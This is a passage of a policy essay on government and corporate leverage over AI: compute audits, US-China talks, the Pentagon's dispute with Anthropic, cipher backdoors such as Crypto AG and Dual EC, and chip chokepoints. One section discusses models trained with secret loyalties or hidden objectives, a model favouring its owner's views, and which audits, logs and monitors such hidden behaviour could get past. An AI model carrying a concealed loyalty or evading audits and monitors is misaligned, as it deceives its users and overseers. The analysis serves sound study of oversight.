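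Outsiders then have to verify the figures. An embedded auditor can read the logs and question staff, but may not be able to publish the evidence. METR, an independent evaluator, had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Neither Beijing nor Washington is likely to accept the conclusions of an auditor from the other country without seeing the evidence. Even domestic auditing is at an early stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed rules specify the pre-emption of state laws in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors they rely on.

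Inspectors enforcing standards across borders would start with a list of chips, compiled from sales records and factory output, and check it against visits to declared data centres. They could then examine a random sample of the chips. If 1% of the chips were doing forbidden work, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with 95% probability. Inspectors would also need trustworthy records of what the chips had been doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are training, and that developers keep enough data for an inspector to repeat parts of the run. This needs secure hardware that isn't ready. The AI Futures Project suggests devices that read the traffic between machines, or refitting data centres so that their chips can run models but not train them.

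Enforcement is fairly simple within one country, where a government can fine a company, revoke its permission to train or cut off its cloud account. Between rival powers, the main penalty for breaking an agreement is that the other side speeds up its AI development again. A long slowdown could make that more dangerous by leaving large amounts of compute ready for a sudden burst of training. For that reason, the AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction".

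### Where a compute limit breaks

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations would in two years permit a model that would need 9 × 10²⁶ today. To hold ability constant, regulators would have to lower the ceiling to about 10²⁵, which would constrain far more companies. A limit on the share of total compute has the same weakness, and the amount it permits also grows as companies buy more chips.

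Inspectors could also miss hidden sites, because they can't take a random sample of chips that aren't on their list. At the speeds assumed earlier for H200s, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,500 chips for 90 days. A site with that many chips would need roughly 45 megawatts, no more than some ordinary factories use. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought about 20 times that much computing power into China by the end of 2025. A research programme would be harder to hide than a single run, however, because it also needs many experiments and skilled people, any of whom might talk.

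A developer could also spread training across many data centres. Sending the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, over a 10-gigabit link takes 160 seconds. If each training step takes 10 seconds, exchanging weights after every step makes training take 17 times as long. Exchanging them every 500 steps adds only about 3%. Google DeepMind researchers did this with much smaller models in 2023, using a method called DiLoCo. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents. That run took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold, so it doesn't show that anyone could train a leading model this way. But it means that a limit on each data centre isn't enough, and that regulators would have to identify who controls the work at all the sites.

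In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also thinks limits on compute are fairly easy to game, and would combine them with safety tests and direct limits on progress. He warns that if nobody prepares a workable method, frightened politicians will choose a crude one, such as shutting down a laboratory. That is a good reason to try the audits now, even if the first ones miss a lot.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

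In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House says "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to include sharing testing methods.

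Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

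The announced results cover talks, warnings and military decisions, but not limits on training or inspections of data centres. An incident channel could still help, because governments that have exchanged honest reports of accidents may find it easier to discuss inspections.

Amodei wants an agreement with China while the United States keeps its export controls. The controls preserve the lead that would make a slowdown tolerable, but they give Beijing little reason to accept inspectors if it can't get the chips either way. Washington could offer chips in return for inspections, which would give it real leverage over how China used them, but it would also give up part of its lead for promises it couldn't fully verify. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely, so a purely American slowdown can't gain much more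 time than that. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes starting a verification process at the United Nations instead. That might win wider acceptance, but the UN doesn't control any chips it could withhold as leverage.

### Matching standards to chokepoints

A gatekeeper does best with a standard it can check from its own position and that the target can meet quickly.

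| Standard | Where to apply leverage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notices, complaint forms, simple age checks | Access to a national market | Cheap to introduce, and anyone can see whether they exist |
| Removal of a clearly illegal kind of content | Payments or market access | The platform can act in days; a vague rule leads it to remove far too much |
| Refusal of a specified dangerous request | Inference API | The provider can add a filter, and testers can try to get past it |
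| Testing before release | Model weights, while still private | Officials can delay a release, but they can't undo a download |
| No unannounced changes after testing | Update channel | Version logs and outside tests can reveal many changes |
| Security of weights and checks on customers | Cloud and chip licences | The data centre's operator controls the building, the machines and the accounts |
| Limits on large training runs | Chips and cloud | Suppliers can count chips before a model exists, though the limit needs constant revision |

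Chip suppliers and cloud providers are poorly placed to enforce rules about a model's answers because they normally can't see those answers. An API provider can enforce such rules within hours, but only on models whose weights stay private.

Standards for a model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend, are hard to enforce from any of these positions. A model can pass every available test and still behave badly in a situation the testers didn't foresee. A regulator could require evaluators inside the company and delay training until they were satisfied, which is roughly what Amodei and the AI Futures Project propose. The leverage would then depend on the evaluators' judgement, which a government could use as a pretext to punish a particular company more easily than it could use a count of chips.

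## Using leverage to weaken or redirect safeguards

Anyone with enough leverage to make a developer add a safeguard can also press it to remove or redirect one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department kept Claude Fable 5 offline until Anthropic made it refuse more requests. Four months earlier, the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic because the company wouldn't let the military use Claude without limits.

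### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and later got their own version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers had. The terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These two limits existed only in the contract, so dropping them would not by itself have changed any of Claude's answers. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

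In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

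Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on February 24, 2026 and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", treating it as a danger to national security, and stop other agencies and military contractors from working with it. Or he might treat Anthropic as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

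Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from the machines that run Claude, because it relies on Amazon and Google for compute and both are military contractors. The formal designation in March was much narrower and kept Anthropic's products out of military systems and the contracts that serve them. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the designation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

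The pressure didn't change Anthropic's terms. Its main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, and the company said that giving up the limits would undermine the reason its founders had created it. The government also weakened its own threat by continuing to deal with Anthropic after the final deadline, which gives a company less reason to give in before the next one. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote "we are very close here". In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model.

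The Pentagon could do without Claude because it had other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Hegseth had been demanding "any lawful use" terms in all AI contracts since January. His treatment of Anthropic may have influenced those eight companies more than Anthropic itself. But their negotiations were private, and Hegseth claimed that other suppliers had never raised concerns like Anthropic's.

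### Two laws and two rulings

In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company's leaders had questioned Claude's use in an earlier operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses media reports in the court record to identify that operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he didn't object to Claude's use in the raid. According to Lawfare, the government also feared that the model contained hidden guardrails.

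Hegseth relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. She found that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

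In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on September 25. It applied a 2018 law about the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. It held that the law requires no bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes.

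The courts disagreed more about the law than about the facts. Lin was right that Anthropic couldn't change an installed model. The appeals court replied, also correctly, that the military will need new versions and that Anthropic's training shapes each of them. Anthropic decides how a new version behaves, but the military can refuse to install it.

The majority's reasoning could make any leading developer a supply chain risk, however, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. The case would be easiest to prove against a company that publishes its safeguards. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, warns that a law against foreign espionage could be used to coerce contractors.

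The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition has a reasonable chance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, notes that the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

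### The directive of June 5

While the cases were under way, Trump turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

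Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads the memorandum as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is slightly narrower than that, because a supplier that only writes a limit into its contract, as Anthropic did, can't switch anything off. But the agencies decide what counts as a pattern of conduct, so a supplier that wants to keep its contracts has good reason to assume the broader reading.

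The ban on unapproved changes is itself partly a safeguard, because it could stop a supplier's rogue employee from secretly altering a model that soldiers rely on. But it also forces a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault to wait for an official's approval before fixing it.

Rozenshtein notes that when the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 a week later, Hegseth celebrated, writing that events had proved him right to expel the company. When one part of a government punishes a developer for having too many limits and another punishes it for having too few, the developer can't easily tell how to avoid punishment, which reduces the leverage behind both demands.

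### Political rules in Washington and Beijing

Governments have also used their power as buyers and regulators to influence what models say about politics. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models shouldn't favour. Under guidance issued that December, agencies must write these principles into their contracts, but vendors can do much of what is required by providing documents about the model and a way for users to report bad answers.

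No published test seems to show that the order changed a model's answers. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, by its own measure, its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than their predecessors. But it had released GPT-5 two weeks after the order, too soon for the order to have influenced its training much. Other developers may have quietly adjusted their models to protect federal sales, and outsiders would struggle to tell such a change from an ordinary update.

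China's rules have had a much clearer effect. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must first pass a security assessment. The 2024 standard requires one set of questions that the model has to refuse and another that it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the second set, so a developer can't pass by making it silent about politics and has to teach it which answers are acceptable.

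The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 political questions. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3%. Training on a censored internet may explain some of the differences in the models' answers. The refusals are better evidence of deliberate control, since a model seldom learns to refuse questions from its training text alone.

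The Chinese government sets a numerical test and can keep a product off the Chinese market. Because the US order states a broad principle and puts only federal contracts at risk, it's unsurprising that its effect is harder to find.

### Crypto AG

These demands were all public, so Anthropic could sue and researchers could test the Chinese models. Targets of secret pressure have no such chance, and the best-documented cases of it are in the communications sector.

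Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. They had its machines designed so that American and German codebreakers could read the messages. In the 1980s the machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the US National Security Agency (NSA) decoded, according to a CIA history that *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020.

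Most of the company's staff knew nothing about the operation. In 1977 the company fired an engineer who had apparently repaired the machines' weakness on his own initiative, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages. Other European intelligence services also learned to exploit the machines. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the operation since 1993.

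The secret lasted 50 years despite many warnings. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, and journalists investigated the company for years afterwards. Several governments stopped buying its machines, but according to the CIA, Iran started buying again almost immediately. The suspicion did limited damage to the company because its customers couldn't prove that anything was wrong with the machines.

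### Dual EC

The NSA later put a similar weakness into a public standard, by most accounts. Dual EC was a random-number generator, a program that produces the unpredictable numbers encryption needs. NIST, the US standards agency, approved it in 2006 with two fixed values, *P* and *Q*, that the NSA had supplied. These are points on a mathematical curve, which one can multiply by a number but can't feasibly divide. The generator held a secret number *s*. It calculated its output from *s × Q* and its next secret number from *s × P*. But if whoever chose the points had picked them so that *P = d × Q*, and had kept *d*, then

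*d × (s × Q) = s × P*

That person could turn an output into the generator's next secret number and predict everything that followed.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007, but companies kept using Dual EC. The security company RSA had made it the default in a popular toolkit under a $10 million contract with the NSA, according to Reuters. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. NIST advised against Dual EC only in 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST then withdrew the generator.

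The network company Juniper used Dual EC in its firewalls, with its own value for *Q*. In 2012 intruders replaced that value with another, which would have let them decrypt traffic that customers thought was private. Because the product already had room for a hidden key, they could substitute their own by changing one number, without stealing the NSA's secret. Juniper found the change in December 2015. Bloomberg later reported that the intruders had links to the Chinese government, and that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to Juniper's use of Dual EC.

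### Salt Typhoon

Since 1994 Congress has openly required American telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap them. In 2024 investigators found that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that the hackers had copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

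Beijing could work out which of its spies the Americans had noticed if it knew whom the US government was wiretapping. A White House official thought the hacking campaign had probably been under way for one to two years. The wiretap systems' legitimate purpose and judicial supervision did not make them harder to break into.

### How this could happen to a model

A government could secretly order a provider to store certain users' requests or to give those users different answers. No order to change answers has come to light, but British law already lets ministers demand technical access from communications companies and forbids the companies to reveal the demand. In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly gave Apple such an order for encrypted backups. Apple instead withdrew its strongest encryption from British users, a change the public could see. The public would see no such change if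 an AI provider altered its answers for a few hundred people.

Insiders at an AI company could act without government involvement. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a company's leaders, or a few employees, could train a model to secretly serve their interests while appearing to work normally for everyone else. The report calls this a secret loyalty. The danger would grow if the company used that model to help build its successors, because they might inherit the loyalty. Like a hidden trigger, the loyalty would be known only to the insiders, but it could affect many kinds of decision.

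No one has found a secret loyalty in a model on the market. A milder, visible case occurred in July 2025, when users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said that the model had inferred it should match its maker's views, and changed the system prompt. If xAI's explanation is right, a model can come to favour its owner without anyone planning it, which makes deliberate loyalty harder to recognise.

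Monitoring systems could become targets, as the wiretap systems did. A provider's logs contain its users' most sensitive requests and its own suspicions about them. Intruders could read the logs to learn which operations the provider had noticed, or change the monitor so that it ignored theirs. Many of the safety proposals discussed earlier would increase this risk, because they require companies to record more data and share it with inspectors. The risk is a good reason to keep fewer records and delete them sooner, though not to abandon monitoring.

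### What each defence would catch

| Defence | What it could catch | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Published behaviour specification | Answers that break a stated rule | Vague rules, and special versions for particular customers |
| Outside audit | A planted loyalty, if auditors can examine the weights and training data | A trigger they don't try, or a change after they leave |
| Log of changes | A quiet edit to a prompt, filter or set of weights | An edit that the log's keeper leaves out |
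| Approval by several parties | A rogue employee or a stolen password | An order that binds the whole company, or owners who are part of the plan |
| Disclosure of government orders | Open pressure, and sometimes a pattern of secret requests | Orders that the recipient may not reveal |

Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with its specification. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for instance, the model should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so the constitution may be a poor guide to what a government customer receives.

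Audits depend heavily on access. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only use the model through an API failed. This suggests that inspectors inside a company have a better chance of finding a hidden objective than outside testers do. Even when outsiders find a problem, they may not be able to fix it. Independent researchers found the weakness in Dual EC within about a year but had no power to make anyone stop using it.

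Requiring several people to approve a change works well against an individual trying to make an improper one. If each of three reviewers had a one in ten chance of letting it through, and they decided independently, all three would do so one time in a thousand. Their decisions are no longer independent if a secret order obliges them all to approve the change. At Crypto AG, the owners themselves wanted the encryption weakened. At least one approver therefore has to be outside the company, and preferably outside the government that might issue the order.

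Disclosure is easy when the law allows it, and Anthropic's announcement of the June letter let members of Congress question the order within days. But American companies may publish only broad ranges for the number of secret national security requests they receive, such as 0 to 499, so readers can't tell whether a company received one or none. A useful reform would let companies say whether any order had required them to change a model, even if they couldn't describe the change.

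### When a government should override a company's limits

A company's safeguards can be wrong, and its executives are not accountable to voters. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to provide suitable access, which was the right outcome.

Refusals are more serious in military use because one at the wrong moment could get people killed. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, during the appeal, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses. Amodei himself has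 said that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions.

These are strong reasons for a government to refuse a product whose limits it can't accept. They don't justify trying to ruin the supplier, especially when eight others are willing to sell. They also don't justify secretly changing the models that everyone else uses.

"All lawful uses" also leaves open who decides what is lawful. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* gives two former officials' assessments of the June directive. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks Congress should set the limits, including a legal ban on the domestic surveillance at issue. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, doubts that many people will trust this administration to police itself. Until Congress acts, the officials who want to use a model will usually be the first to judge whether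 that use is lawful, and if the use is classified, they may be the only ones who do.

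## How targets respond and why leverage wears out

The Pentagon turned to other suppliers when Anthropic refused its terms. Countries and companies that depend on a chokepoint often try to do the same. They can also retaliate with a chokepoint of their own, spread their dependence across several suppliers, or evade the control.

### Replacing the supplier

China is trying to replace Nvidia's chips, mainly with Huawei's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in computing power is wider, with Huawei's output equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

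Chip replacement has gone further in running models than in training them. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but it still trains them largely on Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for an earlier model on Ascend chips, even with help from engineers sent by Huawei.

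Memory is the main shortage. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million Ascend chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the remaining 510,000 or so will depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. China also can't buy the lithography machines it would need to match TSMC's circuits, and probably won't have its own until after 2030. Software may be easier to replace, because Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia's chips have a strong reason to help Huawei improve its programming tools.

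Beijing has steered customers to Huawei by limiting purchases from Nvidia. In August 2025 it urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip (Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, 2025). A month later the internet regulator told Alibaba and others to cancel orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D (Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses*, 2025). Early in 2026 officials reportedly told customs agents to keep out the H200 (HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports*), but by August Beijing was approving some imports.

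The reversals reflect a conflict inside China. Huawei wants a protected market, while Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek want the better U.S. chips, according to a Heritage Foundation commentary summarised in EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips*. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, up from $7.5 billion (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026)), but it can't meet demand and recently raised the price of one Ascend model by 60%. For Chinese developers, self-reliance means higher prices and slower chips.

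Chinese AI companies also still depend on US chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that these chips provide about two-thirds of the AI compute available to China, with 18 percentage points coming from legal purchases, 22 from smuggling and 23 from data centres rented abroad. The rented compute is the most exposed to US restrictions, because chips already in China will keep working whatever the US government does. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule on rented compute "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

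### Retaliating with another chokepoint

Retaliation can work within weeks if the target already has a chokepoint and the agencies to use it. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. By May, Ford had closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it was short of magnets.

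Later that month Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up its licences, and the United States lifted the software restrictions in early July. Less than two weeks later, Washington said it would allow sales of the H20 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the H20 decision as part of the deal on magnets, but Nvidia had also lobbied for it, and some officials wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American chips. The rare-earth controls are therefore a better explanation for the software concession than for the H20 one. Washington gave up only restrictions it had imposed that spring and kept its older controls on faster chips.

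In October 2025 China extended its export controls to five more rare earths and claimed authority over some foreign products made with Chinese materials, much as the United States does with chips. Under a truce agreed three weeks later, China suspended the October controls for a year, and Washington suspended a new rule that extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The US suspension was a larger concession than allowing H20 sales, because the rule would have closed a common way to get around the list.

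The truce is now much shorter. On November 9, 2026, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate suspension of curbs on minerals such as gallium and germanium lasts until January 27 (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). When BIS issued its rule on rented compute a week after the first extension, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). China could carry out the threat without a new law by approving licences more slowly, because the April 2025 licensing requirements are still in force (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

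Even simple technology can be a chokepoint. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes cheap, basic chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took powers to block the company's decisions because it feared that the chief executive was moving technology and production to China. A Dutch court then suspended him. On October 4, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of its chips. Honda halted a plant in Mexico and other carmakers warned of shortages, because testing and approving a substitute can take months. China began allowing exemptions in November, and on November 19 the Dutch government suspended its order. China had made the government back down, but the chief executive stayed suspended and the owner didn't regain control of the company.

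Farrell and Newman address this kind of retaliation in *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Their 2019 article had mostly described hubs that the United States could exploit. They now argue that several powers hold chokepoints and that Washington must expect others to use its own methods against it. China has built an export control system that lets it decide who gets critical materials. Europe has chokepoints too, but finds it hard to agree on using them. Farrell and Newman also worry that the Trump administration is weakening the agencies whose expertise American economic pressure depends on.

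They compare the change to the spread of nuclear weapons, which forced the United States to think about how its rivals would respond. The comparison is useful, but unlike a nuclear threat, a threat to cut off rare earths can weaken the weapon itself, because it leads customers to look for other mines. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for its rare earths.

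Japan shows how long that search can take. China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands, and Japan then funded stockpiles, recycling and an Australian supplier. More than a decade later, China's share of Japan's rare earth imports had fallen from about 90% to about 60%. In the loss formula with σ = 5, that drop cuts the damage from losing Chinese supplies from 44% to about 20%, even though China still provides most of the imports.

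### Spreading dependence

A country that can't replace a supplier may still be able to add others. Several American allies had committed money to this before the June 2026 order against Anthropic. In 2024 Canada set aside C$2 billion for domestic AI compute. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and Britain promised up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. The EU's Data Act also requires cloud companies to help customers leave and, from January 12, 2027, bans switching charges.

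Other commitments were only statements. In November 2025 EU governments signed a declaration on digital sovereignty that doesn't commit them to any spending. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum that middle powers should cooperate on AI to avoid having to choose between great powers and giant cloud companies.

These measures all came before the June order, so the order can't explain them. But it is a better argument for them than their supporters had at the time, because foreign customers of Fable 5 lost the model overnight without having done anything wrong.

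Much of this spending moves the dependence to another layer. Five gigafactories would hold about 500,000 chips, less than a tenth of what Nvidia makes in 2026, and most would probably come from Nvidia or another American designer. Canada gave the Canadian developer Cohere C$240 million for computing at a new data centre in Canada, which the American company CoreWeave agreed to run. Cohere would be less exposed to a foreign power cut or land dispute, but CoreWeave would still control the machines it uses.

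Building substitutes for the chips themselves looks harder still. The EU aimed to produce 20% of the world's chips by 2030, but in 2025 its auditors called this very unlikely and cited a forecast of 11.7%. This supports Tanner and colleagues' conclusion that almost no country can control the full stack.

Middle powers can afford the more modest aim of keeping essential services running during a cut-off. A government could keep downloaded models from more than one country, and a few clusters of about 20 H200 chips to run them for hospitals and ministries. Each cluster would be enough for a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro. These models wouldn't match the best American ones, but having them would make a threat to withdraw the American models less frightening.

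### Evading the control

Evasion is usually the quickest response because the user gets the same product by another route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. EconoTimes cites *New York Times* reporting that China's Ministry of State Security has helped companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips for at least two years. If so, American investigators who catch one trader do little to discourage the people behind the trade.

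Some evasion happens before a control exists. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory by the time American restrictions took effect in December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Traders are reportedly stockpiling Nvidia chips again in case enforcement tightens. Imposing a control without warning makes it more effective but leaves honest customers no time to adjust.

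Smuggled chips cost more, and buyers can't count on repairs or a second delivery. Smuggling may still slow China's search for a replacement, because developers who can get Nvidia chips keep writing software for them. If Washington closes the smuggling and rental routes, it will reduce China's compute now but also send Huawei some of its most demanding customers.

### Does each use speed up the exit?

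Castro warns in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (2026) that sweeping new restrictions could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors. Chinese experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times also expect American pressure to speed up China's move to domestic chips (*US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, 2026). Beijing wants the restrictions lifted, so it has an interest in saying this whether or not it is true.

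Russia's experience with payment cards supports the general claim. In 2014 Visa and Mastercard stopped serving some Russian banks because of American sanctions, and Russia set up its own system for domestic card payments. That fairly small cut-off gave Russia eight years to prepare, so when both companies left the country in 2022, Russians could still use their cards at home, though not abroad.

The evidence is more mixed for Chinese chips. Beijing created its first large national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the broad American controls, so it would have pursued self-reliance anyway. But the controls probably made Chinese companies much more willing to buy domestic chips.

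People who expect hubs to last point to scale. A company that makes more chips can spend more on the next design, and a foundry wastes fewer wafers as it gains experience. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. On those assumptions, the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia is growing faster and improving its chips more.

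These two views are compatible if one is about Nvidia's lead and the other about what China can do without Nvidia. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is no more than 18% of what Nvidia might make in 2028, so Nvidia would still be far ahead. But it is between half and about three-quarters of what Nvidia will make in 2026, which is plenty to train models like today's.

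A hub can therefore stay dominant for decades but lose its power to deny any particular ability within a few years. Staying ahead of rivals matters more in a commercial or military race, while denying a fixed level of ability matters more for preventing misuse, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model appears.

### How quickly users can leave each position

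The table gives separate times for switching to an adequate substitute and switching to one as good as the original. The times are rough and assume the user has money and competent staff.
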